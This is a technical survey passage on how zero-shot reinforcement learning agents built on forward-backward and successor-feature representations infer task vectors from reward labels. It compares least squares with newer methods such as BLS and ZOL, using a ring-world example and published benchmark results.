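If d must be finite, the choice of features determines which rewards fall outside their span. In the maze experiments of Touati and colleagues, agents whose features captured only the (x, y) position could not reach goals, because every reward in the span has the form ax + by. In a square room centered at the origin with evenly spread labels, a goal at (0.2, 0.1) gives a z that points in the direction of the goal, and the agent walks past the goal into the corner. Adding x² + y² and a constant as features would put the negative squared distance to any goal in the span, although these features contain no new information about the state. Some tasks can be solved without carefully chosen features. In the same experiments, even features from an untrained random network did well with the four-legged robot.

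Training can also shrink the span without anyone intending it. A simple way to learn features is to predict the next state's features from the current ones and the action. The predictions would be perfect if every state had the same features, but then the features would be useless. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that the usual safeguards prevent complete collapse, yet the features of different states still grow more alike during training. Their remedy adds the penalty

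‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is zero only if the features are uncorrelated and equally large. A weight of 0.01 on this penalty was enough to prevent the collapse. This keeps the d features from duplicating one another, but it doesn't ensure that they suit the user's tasks.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) examines which d features give the highest expected return when the tasks are not known in advance. The best features are the same for all three kinds of random task it considers: an independent random reward in every state, a single random goal, and several rewards of random size and sign in random states.

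The best features are the rewards for which the choice of action matters most. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the average action of a reference policy in the same state. Among all rewards with the same average squared size, the best features have the largest average squared advantage. On the ring, with γ = 0.9 and a reference policy that chooses among the three actions at random, the values for rewards on the state the agent arrives in are as follows.

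| Reward, scaled to an average square of 1 | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|
| Sine or cosine, one wave around the ring | 4.6 |
| Two waves | 1.8 |
| Three waves | 0.8 |
| Alternating between even and odd states | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0 |

By this criterion, the sine and cosine are the best two features for the ring on average across tasks, even though they fail on all three tasks above.

Ollivier's result may explain why FB and Laplacian features did best in the experiments of Touati and colleagues. When an environment is deterministic and γ is close to 1, the best features come from the matrix Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)\*. Here Δ is the Laplacian of the reference policy, Δ⁻¹ is the policy's matrix of discounted future visits, and the star denotes time reversal. Laplacian features come from Δ + Δ\*, and FB approximates Δ⁻¹ without making it symmetric. These differences matter where movement has a preferred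 direction, but they disappear on the ring with a random reference policy, where moving left is as likely as moving right.

In the same paper, Ollivier also proved a result about training losses that measure how far the predicted values are from satisfying the consistency condition for successor features. Averaged over tasks, this error depends only on the number of independent features, so it can't be used to judge which features are better.

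The analysis holds only if the policy stays close to the reference policy. Without that restriction, the answer can change completely. In the paper on training directly for average return, Ollivier considered a single feature, independent random rewards and an agent that can reach any state and stay there. With γ close to 1, the best feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else. The agent in effect compares the rewards of those two states and goes to the one with the higher reward. On the ring, if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, this earns 0.56 per step in the long run, compared with 0.40 for the cosine. But a goal in any of the other six states gives z = 0.

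Ollivier takes such narrow features as a sign that independent random rewards are a poor model of real tasks, and suggests training on a mixture of dense rewards and goals. It is unclear how well this works. The analysis of the best features also does not include an algorithm for learning them, and both papers use the same features for every task.

### Features that depend on the task

Someone who knows that the rewards are in one corner of a room would want features that describe this corner in detail. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, make this possible by computing the task vector in blocks:

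z₁ = E[r(s) B₁(s)]

z₂ = E[r(s) B₂(s, z₁)]

z₃ = E[r(s) B₃(s, z₁, z₂)], and so on.

The first block gives a rough description of the task. The features of each later block depend on the blocks already computed, so they are called auto-regressive. The policy receives all the blocks together as z.

On the ring, let B₁ be the cosine and sine. Goals at states 0 and 2 give the same z₁, (0.125, 0.125), as a single goal at state 1 with reward 1.41. Suppose B₂ has learned to compare the state that z₁ points to with its neighbors. In this case, B₂ would be 1 at state 1, −1 at states 0 and 2, and 0 elsewhere. The two goals then give z₂ = −0.25 and the single goal gives z₂ = 0.18, so the policy can tell the tasks apart. If z₁ pointed to state 5, B₂ would compare state 5 with states 4 and 6, so one extra number can separate such tasks anywhere on the ring.

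The optimality theorem carries over. If F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′, z) matches the successor measure exactly and z satisfies z = E[r(s)B(s, z)], then π_z is optimal. An equation with z on both sides would generally be hard to solve, but the block structure makes this one easy because each block of z depends only on earlier blocks.

Cetin and colleagues also proved that two blocks can approximate any continuous rule for turning rewards into task vectors, but their proof gives the first block one number per state, so z₁ is the complete list of rewards. With a small d, the agent still represents only a d-dimensional family of rewards exactly. That family is now a curved surface instead of a flat subspace, and it may pass closer to the tasks people want.

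Splitting the features into blocks gave a modest benefit in experiments. In one test, a simulated Jaco robot arm had to reach eight goals, four of them in the corners of its space. Cetin and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 dimensions and used 100,000 labeled states per task. They first trained the policy to give more weight to recorded actions with above-average value, as estimated by F. At 128 dimensions, this more than doubled the score of ordinary FB, and splitting the features into four blocks then added about 15%. For walking and running robots, the blocks helped slightly on tasks unlike those in the training data, except for the humanoid. On nine standard locomotion datasets, the total score rose from 696 to 720, a difference within the margin of error.

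Cetin and colleagues conclude that expressivity may not be the main bottleneck in these environments, and mention limited exploration and the environments' simplicity as possible reasons. That seems right for the tasks they tested, but the rewards for those tasks may also have been easy to express. Each arm task had a single goal, and a blurred reward can still indicate where that goal is. A test with two goals, or with a goal beside a hazard, would better show what the blocks add.

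Auto-regressive features have several costs:

- **Noisier training.** Ordinary FB can use a different task vector for every transition in a training batch and still compare all pairs of states cheaply. Since B now depends on z, Cetin and colleagues used one vector per batch, which increased the variance and lengthened training. Ordinary FB did only slightly worse when they restricted it in the same way.
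- **Slower inference.** The agent has to compute the blocks one after another, with an average over the labeled states for each. This is still quick compared with training a policy.
- **Fewer value estimates.** With ordinary FB, F(s, a, z)ᵀz′ estimates how well the policy for one task would do on another task with vector z′. With auto-regressive features, the estimate is valid only when both vectors are the same, so the agent can no longer use it to compare its stored policies on a new reward.

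### Learned reward encoders

A neural network can also replace the formula for z. Frans and colleagues did this in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024). According to Cetin and colleagues, the method generates artificial rewards from random neural networks, random linear functions and random goals. It then trains an encoder to identify a reward from a few labeled states, along with policies that act on the encoder's output. The encoder can be nonlinear, so it could in principle give a reward with goals at 0 and 2 a different code from a reward with a single goal at 1.

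This approach depends on a chosen set of tasks. Cetin and colleagues note that the environment's dynamics play no role in forming its features, whereas FB learns its features from the dynamics. Ollivier adds that it is unclear how much performance depends on the choice of random networks. Given exact and varied labels, least squares recovers any reward in the span of the features, even one unlike any seen in training. A learned encoder has no comparable guarantee. If its training rewards never included a goal beside a hazard, it may give that task the code of a more familiar one, such as a goal on its own. On the ring, this mistake would happen to help, because the agent would go to state 0 and stay there.

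## When an error in the inferred reward changes behavior

On the ring, the reconstructed reward is off by up to 0.75 in each of two tasks. The agent reaches the goal when the only goal is at state 0, but earns nothing when there are goals at states 0 and 2. The size of the reward error therefore doesn't determine the suboptimality gap, which is the return of the best policy for the true reward minus the return of the selected policy.

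### A bound on the lost return

In October 2026, Tu and colleagues proved that the gap depends on two quantities:

suboptimality gap ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞

Here Δr is the reconstructed reward minus the true reward, and ‖Δr‖∞ is its largest absolute value in any state. ΔM is the selected policy's discounted visits minus those of the best policy. ‖ΔM‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all states, for the starting state that makes this sum largest. The proof is short:

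1. A return is a sum of visits times rewards, so the gap equals −Σ ΔM(s) r(s).
2. Replacing r by r̂ − Δr turns this into Σ ΔM(s) Δr(s) − Σ ΔM(s) r̂(s).
3. The selected policy is the best one for r̂, so Σ ΔM(s) r̂(s) is at least zero, and leaving it out can only raise the total.
4. What remains is at most the sum of the absolute visit differences times the largest reward error.

In the task with goals at 0 and 2, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in state 1. The best policy steps to one of the goals and stays there, for a return of 10. The selected policy stays in state 1 and earns 0, although its predicted return is 10 × 0.35 = 3.5. Compared with the best policy, it makes 10 more discounted visits to state 1 and 10 fewer to the goal, so ‖ΔM‖₁ is 20. The bound is 20 × 0.75 = 15, and the actual gap is 10.

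With a single goal at state 0, the selected policy makes the same visits as the best one, provided both break the tie at state 4 the same way. ΔM and the bound are then zero, however badly r̂ matches r. The loss is also zero if r̂ equals r. Least squares minimizes only the mismatch between r̂ and r, which it usually cannot reduce to zero.

The bound is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because computing ΔM requires the best policy, and a user who had that policy would not need task inference. Without ΔM, a user can only use its largest possible value, 2/(1 − γ), which occurs when the two policies never visit the same state. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then informative only if the reward error is below 0.5 in every state.

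The reward error is partly arbitrary, because shrinking r̂ or adding a constant to it changes Δr but not the policy. In the example with two goals, shrinking r̂ almost to zero and adding 0.5 lowers the largest error to about 0.5. The bound then falls to about 10, which is the true gap, even though the agent behaves the same way.

### Why the order of states matters more than the average error

An agent that can reach any state and stay there gets most of its long-run return from the state where it settles. Its return therefore depends mostly on which state has the highest r̂, and the average error is of little use in predicting that. The table compares three task vectors for a single goal at state 0, with the agent starting in state 1.

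| Task vector | Mean squared error | Agent settles at | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0), from least squares | 0.094 | state 0 | 10 |
| (0.125, −0.125) | 0.109 | state 7 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.375 | state 0 | 10 |

The vector in the middle row fits the reward much better than (1, 0) does, but it puts the peak one state too far along.

Tu and colleagues point out that this is a particular risk when most states have low but varied rewards and only a few have high ones. Least squares then mainly fits the low-reward states. For example, on a ring of 1,000 states, let the reward fall smoothly from 0.5 at state 0 to −0.5 on the far side, except that state 500 has a reward of 1.5. One sine and one cosine as features account for 97% of the mean squared reward. Yet an agent that starts in state 500 walks away from it, for a return of about −5 instead of the 15 it would get by staying.

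An agent can also act well despite a large residual. If the only reward on that ring is a 1 at state 0, the features account for just 0.2% of the mean squared reward, but an exact agent still finds the goal. The size of the residual is therefore weak evidence of how good the policy is. A small error in every state would be much better evidence of a good policy. If no state is off by more than 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an exact agent loses at most 0.2 in discounted return. However, the user can check the error only in the labeled states.

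A reconstructed reward can rank the states correctly and still change the agent's behavior. Suppose the true reward is 1 at state 0 and 0.5 at state 3, and the agent starts in state 3. Walking to state 0 gives a return of 8.1, and staying gives 5. If the reconstruction is perfect except that it assigns 0.9 to state 3, the order of the states is unchanged, but the agent stays because it predicts a return of 9 for staying. The size of the reward differences matters because rewards that take longer to reach are discounted more. Tu and colleagues' BLS method relies on a link between similar rankings and similar visits, which they accordingly describe as an empirical observation, not a theorem.

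### Why the agent shows no doubt

Least squares returns one vector, without error bars or alternatives. Rescaling leaves only the vector's direction, which the policy follows regardless of how uncertain the estimate is.

The agent's predicted value doesn't help detect the error, because it is computed from the reconstructed reward. A single goal at state 1 with a reward of 1.41 gives the same task vector z as goals at states 0 and 2, so the agent predicts a return of 3.5 for both tasks. It earns 14.1 with the single goal and 0 with the two goals. After z is rescaled to length √2, the agent predicts 14.1 for both tasks, although no policy could earn more than 10 with the two goals.

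A predicted value differs from a confidence estimate, such as the probability a forecaster assigns to an event. If the forecaster is calibrated, about 80% of the events to which it assigns a probability of 80% occur. A standard zero-shot agent doesn't assign probabilities to its possible tasks, and a high predicted value means only that r̂ is high in the states the agent predicts it will visit.

Adding error bars to the regression would solve only part of the problem. With 8,000 random labels for the task with goals at 0 and 2, the standard error of the vector's direction is about one degree, while neighboring states are 45 degrees apart. The estimate is precise but points to the wrong state, and more labels would only make it more precise. The error bars reflect noise and a shortage of labels, but not the part of the reward that the features can't represent. The residual does reflect that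 part, but its relative size doesn't predict failure, since it is just as large in the single-goal task, where the agent succeeds.

### Errors elsewhere in the agent

Even a perfect task vector can lead to poor behavior. Di Ventura and colleagues divide the loss in value into parts. For successor features with one policy per task vector, their bound has the form

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (largest reward error) + C · (largest error in ψ),

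where C depends on the task. The reward term is the bound of Tu and colleagues for policies whose visits never overlap. The other term, the approximation error, covers everything the networks learned imperfectly.

They also use the term "inference error" to mean a failure to find or represent the right policy, not a mistake in computing z. Their bound for FB has no reward term because they count anything the product FᵀB cannot represent as inference error. In the ring task with goals at 0 and 4, successor features would thus have a reward error and FB would have an inference error, although z = 0 in both cases.

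Di Ventura and colleagues calculated these terms exactly in a four-room grid world with 104 states. With more features, the reward error of successor features fell to zero, but their approximation error rose. For FB, the factorization error fell while the approximation error rose. The total error stayed similar across methods. Enlarging the span can therefore replace one source of error with another, and a user who sees only the final return might not notice.

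**Inaccurate successor features.** *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an agent that had to make a simulated walker stand. One received the physical state and the other two camera images. In all three, the reconstructed reward was higher for recorded trajectories with higher true returns, which suggests that φ and z were sound. But the ordinary image-based agent's predicted values were only weakly related to the true returns, and it performed worse.

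The remaining version also used images, but trained its image encoder separately, to predict the effects of actions. Its predicted values followed the returns closely. In a larger test, this change alone raised the average return over four walker tasks from 231 to 396, but made almost no difference for the cheetah (599 and 598). The encoder also supplies the input to φ, so better task inference may account for some of the gain.

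During training, the agent estimates the value of the next action its policy would take, even if the data contain no such action. If the estimate for an action missing from the data is too high, the policy prefers that action, and no recorded outcome corrects the error. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) trained FB agents in a maze on progressively smaller and less varied datasets. The predicted values rose as the data got worse, while the actual returns stayed low, so a high predicted value can be a symptom of poor data.

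Penalizing high values for unseen actions, as in the earlier test without leftward moves, helped most when data were scarce. The scores below are averages over four simulated environments.

| Training data | FB | FB with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions | 99 | 148 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 267 |

More reward labels at test time would not have closed this gap, because the error is in F and the policies.

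Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that the visit counts FB predicted in two walker tasks were often negative, although real counts can't be, and that many were enormous. Just enlarging the networks didn't improve performance. Negative counts alone don't prove that a policy is bad, because on the ring, the sine and cosine also give negative counts for states on the far side, yet the agent still ranks its actions correctly for a single goal.

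Tirinzoni and colleagues report that FB agents with a finite d and poor data coverage tend to learn only a few distinct policies. Different task vectors then produce much the same behavior, so correcting the vector has little effect. Running the agent on random vectors can reveal this. When Sun and colleagues did so with a walker, the agent that received physical states moved in many different ways, while the one that received images had a narrower range of movements.

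**Changed dynamics.** Suppose someone swaps the ring agent's left and right controls after training. The agent starts in state 2 with the correct task vector for reaching state 0, but it moves away from the goal and ends up stepping back and forth around state 4. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* reports that standard FB cannot produce reasonable policies when the dynamics change. Adding a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience raised returns by up to a factor of two.

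Noisy sensors can cause errors in both the inferred task and the policy. Jeen separated these errors by choosing which parts of an FB agent received noisy observations. Noise in the input to B made the agent misidentify the task, while noise in the inputs to F and the policy made it misidentify its state.

### Task vectors unlike those in training

Rescaling gives a task vector a length similar to those seen in training, but in 50 dimensions its direction can still be very different. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen therefore state that FB policies are optimal on the condition that the inferred vector lies within the training distribution of task vectors.

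Designers must decide how to spread training over these directions. Tirinzoni and colleagues train their agent on a mix of vectors from recorded motions, vectors from states the agent has visited, and random points on the sphere. Many other agents train mostly on random points. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) that most random points define tasks that teach the agent little, because these tasks reward combinations of features that no behavior can change much.

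Their argument compares the returns of different policies on the same task. Let ψ^π be the discounted sum of features that policy π collects from its starting states, so that its return is (ψ^π)ᵀz. For random vectors of length 1, the variance of the return across policies is on average

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d,

where the λs measure how much ψ^π varies in each of d perpendicular directions. If 98 useless features join the two on the ring, the sum stays the same while d rises from 2 to 100. The variance falls by a factor of 50, and the differences between good and bad policies become harder to detect amid training noise.

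As a remedy, Bendib and colleagues cut random pieces out of the recorded trajectories, add up the discounted features in each piece and scale each sum to length 1. They fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw the training tasks from it. Across three simulated bodies and several kinds of features, this raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average. The gain was largest in high dimensions. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents trained on random vectors nearly failed on the cheetah and walker tasks, while the new sampling kept performance fairly stable.

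The variance formula may not fully explain these results because it assumes vectors of length 1. Touati and colleagues used vectors of length √d, which makes the variance d times larger, so it no longer shrinks as d grows. The useless features would still be extra inputs for the policy network to ignore, and that might be enough to cause problems.

Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that drawing every vector from the data may also give too little training to behaviors that are possible but rare in the data. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen saw a related effect with their penalty on small datasets. The average score was 108 when they applied the penalty only to the task vectors of recorded states, compared with 148 when they used the full training distribution.

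These results also complicate the earlier finding that least squares failed more often as the number of features grew. In that case, switching to BLS was enough to restore success. Bendib and colleagues got their results by changing the training while keeping the usual least-squares or FB inference, which suggests that their original agents had not learned good policies. A drop in performance at high d could therefore come from inference errors or from poorly learned policies.

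### Comparing the inferred vector with one found by search

To find out whether task inference is at fault, a researcher can keep the agent fixed, try many task vectors and measure the true return of the policy each one selects. If some vector does much better than the inferred one, the agent already had a better policy that inference failed to select. If even the best vector does much worse than a policy trained directly on the true reward, the problem probably lies in the agent's set of policies.

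The search must compare policies by their measured returns. If it uses the inferred reward instead, the inferred vector scores highest by construction, because π_z is the best policy for φ(s)ᵀz. The researcher should also retest the highest-scoring vector in new episodes, since the highest of many noisy scores is probably partly luck.

On the ring, with γ = 0.9, the comparison gives these returns:

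| Situation | Inferred vector | Best vector found | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals at 0 and 2, start in state 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Goal at 0, controls swapped, start in state 2 | 0 | 4.7 | 9 |

In the task with two goals, the whole loss comes from inference, because the vector (1, 0) selects a policy that is optimal for the reward even though the reward is outside the span.

The comparison is misleading when the controls are swapped. The best vector points to state 4, directly opposite the goal, but the agent moves the wrong way when it tries to go there and ends up stepping on and off state 0. The original vector described the task correctly, and the search compensated for the change in the dynamics. Repeating the test under the original dynamics would show this.

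Tu and colleagues made a similar comparison with Meta Motivo's method, FB-CPR, on 50 target poses in HumEnv. They didn't need a search, because B(g) provided a second vector for each goal.

| Source of the task vector | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Least squares on a reward for being close to the pose | 14.4% |
| Average of B over the 100 recorded states closest to the pose | 16.4% |
| B(g) for the exact pose | 50.0% |

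All three rows used the same agent, so it was capable of reaching many of the poses it missed when given the least-squares vector. The comparison doesn't show why that vector failed. It may have specified the wrong behavior, or it may have been unlike the vectors used in training, which came from three sources, including B(s) for states the agent had visited.

If a search finds nothing better than least squares, better vectors may still exist. Tu and colleagues also tested two methods, ReLA and LoLA, that adjust z using 20 episodes with reward labels. Averaged over five kinds of features on OGBench, ReLA succeeded in 20.8% of trials and LoLA in 27.7%, compared with 28.7% for least squares. BLS reached 35.1% with the same agents, so there were better vectors that ReLA and LoLA did not find.

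## Better inference from the same labels

A pretrained agent often contains a better policy than the one that least squares selects. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) froze the policies of agents trained on simulated walkers, cheetahs and quadrupeds, and searched for better task vectors over three million training steps. Searches that used the true reward consistently found better policies than searches that used the reconstructed reward, even when both used only recorded data. Searching on the reconstructed reward also improved performance, by 10 to 15% with HILP features. It could not have done so if the agent's training had been perfect.

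Such a search trains a new value function for every task. Two methods from 2026 are designed to get some of the same benefit from a short calculation on the labels that least squares would use. Both leave the agent unchanged and choose z differently.

### Separating high rewards from low ones

BLS, short for "Beyond Least Squares", is the method that Tu and colleagues built on their bound for the suboptimality gap. It tries to reduce both the reward error and the difference in visits:

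1. Choose a threshold τ. Put the labeled states with a reward of at least τ in a group G, and the others in a group N.
2. Compute the least-squares vector ẑ and use it as the starting point.
3. Take a gradient step on z that lowers the sum of two losses.
4. Rescale z to length 1, and repeat steps 3 and 4 500 times.

The soft-margin loss widens the gap in reconstructed reward between the groups:

L(z) = log Σ exp(−φ(s)ᵀz) + log Σ exp(φ(s)ᵀz),

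where the left sum runs over G and the right sum over N. The exponentials give most weight to the states that are most out of place, namely those in G with the lowest reconstructed reward and those in N with the highest. A simpler loss would compare only the worst state of each group, but it would ignore all other errors and be harder to minimize by gradient steps.

The trust-region loss keeps the new reconstruction close to the old one:

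R(z) = E[(φ(s)ᵀz − φ(s)ᵀẑ)²].

BLS minimizes L(z) + λR(z). Reducing λ moves the result away from least squares and gives more weight to separating the groups. R compares reconstructed rewards instead of vectors, so a change in z adds little to R if it involves only features that hardly vary.

Each group has its own logarithm, which prevents a large group from outweighing a small one. For example, duplicating every label in N adds log 2 to the loss but does not change the best z. This addresses the earlier example of a ring with 1,000 states, where state 500 has the highest reward but least squares points to state 0, the top of a smooth slope. If G contains only state 500 and both vectors have length 1, the BLS loss is lowest at state 500 when λ is below about 1 and at state 0 when λ is larger.

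The threshold matters just as much here. If G is the top 5% of states, it contains state 500 and 49 states around state 0, and the loss is again lowest near state 0.

Apart from the starting vector, BLS uses the rewards only to sort states into groups. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't affect the soft-margin loss, provided the threshold shifts by the same amount. But the loss also doesn't reflect differences in reward between states within G or within N.

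The link between this loss and the agent's visits is a conjecture. Tu and colleagues assume that an optimal policy visits high-reward states more often than low-reward ones, and that rewards with similar rankings lead to similar visits. The first assumption can fail when the agent cannot reach the high-reward states. In their experience, the second holds in most practical settings, but it can fail when distances matter, as in the earlier example with rewards at states 0 and 3.

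### Results on sparse rewards

Tu and colleagues tested BLS on nine OGBench domains with joint readings as input, using 10,000 labels per task. G contained the states with the maximum reward. Besides the feature types discussed earlier, they included ICVF, which learns features by predicting values for many possible intentions. The last column of the table gives the least-squares results that Bagatella and colleagues obtained with their own agents on the same domains.

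| Features | Least squares | BLS | Least squares, Bagatella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% | 14.8% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% | 30.9% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 38.0% |
| FB | 40.8% | 44.8% | 39.0% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 38.0% |

The average rose for every feature type, and some gains on single domains were large. With TD-JEPA features, success at moving a single cube rose from 20.3% to 55.9%, and with HILP features, success at moving two cubes rose from 2.8% to 25.6%. The averages also rose with camera images as input, by 0.1 points (ICVF) to 6.0 points (HILP).

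BLS did worse than least squares in eight of the 45 combinations of features and domains. The largest losses were with ICVF features on the single cube (19.5% to 13.3%) and with FB in the large maze that requires combining pieces of recorded paths (51.5% to 45.7%). On the single cube, BLS did worse with three of the five feature types, although its largest gain was also in that domain.

The improvement looks smaller in the last column. BLS scored only about one point higher than the least-squares agents of Bagatella and colleagues with HILP features, and lower with ICVF features. Bagatella and colleagues tuned every method over a grid of settings and added 1 to every reward during inference, and either choice might explain their higher scores. Tu and colleagues' own comparison is still the better test of the inference step, because both methods used the same agents and labels. But a user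 with a well-tuned agent may gain less from BLS than the 8.0 points reported for HILP.

### Results on dense rewards

When most states have some reward, there is no obvious set of goal states, so Tu and colleagues put the top 5% of labeled states in G. They set λ so that the cosine similarity between the new z and the starting z was 0.95, a turn of about 18 degrees.

Tu and colleagues found that BLS improved returns on 18 of 20 DeepMind Control tasks, averaged over four feature types, and raised the overall average from 563 to 619. The averaging hides many small losses with individual feature types. With FB alone, 10 of the 20 tasks got worse. FB's average still rose from 553 to 599, but about four fifths of that gain came from two tasks in which a point mass moves in a loop or a square.

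On the simulated humanoid, BLS improved 42 of 45 tasks compared with least squares. However, Meta Motivo doesn't normally use least squares for rewards. Its standard formula is a weighted average,

z ∝ E[exp(10 r(s)) r(s) B(s)],

in which the exponential gives a label of 1 about 148 times the weight of a label of 0.5. The table shows the average return over five separately trained agents, as a percentage of an expert's.

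| Source of z | Return |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 49.6% |
| Exponentially weighted average | 61.3% |
| Average of B over the states in G | 61.4% |
| BLS, starting from least squares | 64.8% |
| BLS, starting from the weighted average | 70.0% |

Averaging B over the high-reward states, without any optimization, thus gave more than three quarters of BLS's improvement over least squares. The advantage over the usual formula was 3.5 points, or 8.7 points when BLS started from that formula's vector.

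BLS added little when the starting vector was already good. For the 50 target poses, BLS starting from B(g) raised the success rate from 50.0% to 51.6%, a smaller change than the variation between runs.

### Comparison with goal-conditioned training

Each OGBench task is to reach a goal state, so one could also train an agent directly to reach goals and give it the goal state at test time. Tu and colleagues trained such an agent from scratch for each domain, using the same HILP approach to representing states. It succeeded in 37.7% of trials. The zero-shot agent succeeded in 39.1% with BLS and 31.1% with least squares.

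The goal-conditioned agent trained on the kind of task used in the test and didn't have to infer the goal from rewards. The zero-shot agent matched it despite these advantages, which suggests that training for a whole family of rewards reduces performance only slightly on these goals, once the task vector is good enough. The 1.4-point difference is too small to rank the two approaches, since each average comes from three random seeds. The results also varied by domain, with BLS better in several mazes and goal-conditioned training better at moving two cubes and at the scene with several objects.

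### Predicting which states a policy will visit

Least squares and the FB average weight each state by how common it is in the labeled data. Fitting the common states accurately helps little if the policy will spend its time elsewhere. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (ZOL; Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) instead weights states by how often the candidate policy is expected to visit them.

The weights are density ratios. Let d_z(s) be the discounted share of time that π_z spends in state s, which is 1 − γ times its successor measure, averaged over the starting states. The ratio w_z(s) = d_z(s)/ρ(s) compares this share with how common the state is in the data. FB approximates the successor measure by FᵀBρ, so dividing by ρ leaves

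w_z(s) ≈ (1 − γ) μ(z)ᵀB(s),

where μ(z) is the average of F over the starting states and the actions that π_z takes there. An agent can therefore estimate the ratios for any z without further training. For a policy on the ring that always stays in state 3, the exact ratio is 8 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere if the data cover all states equally. Averaging w_z(s)r(s) over the data then gives the reward in state 3, which is what the policy earns per step.

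ZOL starts from the FB average and changes z by gradient steps to maximize

E_ρ[w_z(s)(r(s) − r̄)] − λ₁E_ρ[(w_z(s) − 1)²] − λ₂‖z − z₀‖²,

where r̄ is the average reward and z₀ the starting vector, with both vectors at their standard length. Subtracting r̄ prevents a constant bonus from favoring policies that do nothing. The λ₁ term penalizes policies whose visits differ greatly from the data, where the estimates are least reliable, and the λ₂ term limits how far z can move. Because FB can predict negative visit counts, Asadulaev and colleagues also pass the ratios through a function that makes them positive, rescale them to an average of 1 and cap the largest ones.

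Without these corrections, the method would have no new information about the reward. The estimated return would be

(1 − γ) μ(z)ᵀE_ρ[r(s)B(s)],

which depends on the labels only through the FB average. For an exactly trained agent, the FB average itself would maximize this expression. Any improvement must therefore come from errors in the agent's training, which the search can partly work around, or from the corrections, which make the weights a nonlinear function of B.

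### How well the reweighting works

On 16 DeepMind Control tasks, Asadulaev and colleagues report an average return of 627.2, compared with 592.5 for ordinary FB, with an improvement on every task. They chose the settings, including the number of steps and the penalties, separately for each task. They also tried 72 combinations of settings on all 16 tasks and found that the choice hardly mattered, but the averages were between 593.7 and 596.5, only slightly above FB's. Unless that test differed in some other way, most of the reported gain may depend on choosing settings for each task, which requires knowing how well each combination performs on that task.

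On eight OGBench domains, the average success rate rose from 45% to 47%. On the humanoid, 31 of 45 tasks improved. The return for raising one arm high while keeping the other low rose from 43 to 241, but the return for another arm pose fell from 258 to 160, and the return for one of the splits fell from 132 to 53.

Tu and colleagues later compared the methods on FB agents in their nine OGBench domains. ZOL and least squares had similar averages, 40.2% and 40.8%, but the results behind those averages differed widely.

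| Domain | Least squares | ZOL | BLS from least squares | BLS from ZOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene with several objects | 7.6% | 33.5% | 9.6% | 35.3% |
| Button puzzle | 5.7% | 13.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Medium maze, combining paths | 69.9% | 51.9% | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Large maze, combining paths | 51.5% | 37.9% | 45.7% | 36.0% |
| Average of nine domains | 40.8% | 40.2% | 44.8% | 44.3% |

In the scene domain, ZOL found policies that least squares and BLS both missed. It did worse in the mazes that require combining recorded paths, possibly because a policy that joins several paths can visit states in very different proportions from those in the data. Starting BLS from ZOL's vector usually preserved ZOL's strengths and weaknesses. Choosing the right method for each task would work better than using any one of them for every task, but neither paper offers a way to predict which method suits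 a task.

### What a different z cannot fix

The three difficult tasks on the ring of eight states show how much the results depend on the reward. The features are again one sine and one cosine. BLS uses a small λ and puts only the goals in G, and ZOL uses γ close to 1 and no penalties.

| Task | Least squares | BLS | ZOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at 0, hazard at 1 | settles at 6 or 7 | settles at 0 | settles at 7 |
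| Goals at 0 and 2 | settles at 1 | settles at 1 | settles at 1 |
| Goals at 0 and 4 | no preference | settles at 2 or 6 | settles at 0 or 4 |

BLS solves the task with a hazard because it treats the hazard like any other state in N, so the penalty no longer shifts the peak away from the goal. Again with vectors of length 1, this works only for λ below about 0.7, and with a larger λ the agent stops at state 7.

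With two goals, the soft-margin loss has a different problem. It is low only if every state in G has a high reconstructed reward, but the agent needs to reach only one of them. For goals at 0 and 2, the best compromise is state 1. For goals at 0 and 4, it is one of the two states farthest from both. All three methods start from a zero vector in that task, so the table assumes that something, such as uneven sampling, gives the search a direction. Uneven sampling would lead least squares to one of the goals, and BLS with a small λ would then move the agent away from it. ZOL solves this task because, once the ratios are positive, a policy that stays at one goal gains more there than it loses at the other.

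In all three tasks the agent has a policy that goes to state 0, so a better choice of z could solve them. But a method that keeps the agent fixed can't succeed if no π_z performs the task, and it will struggle to use the labels if the features don't include the relevant variables. For example, the G1 controller that Swaminathan and colleagues studied has no input for the position of a door, so BLS could only separate the robot's body states by how often they happened to occur with an open door.

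Retraining the features can help where better inference does not. Nakshbandi's sparse features scored 48.4% on OGBench with plain least squares, compared with 45.3% for BLS on the original TD-JEPA features. The sparse features did better in the medium maze that requires combining paths (79.6% against 59.5%), while BLS did better with the single cube (55.9% against 46.0%). The agents came from different research groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that retraining the features and improving inference address partly separate problems and might work well together.

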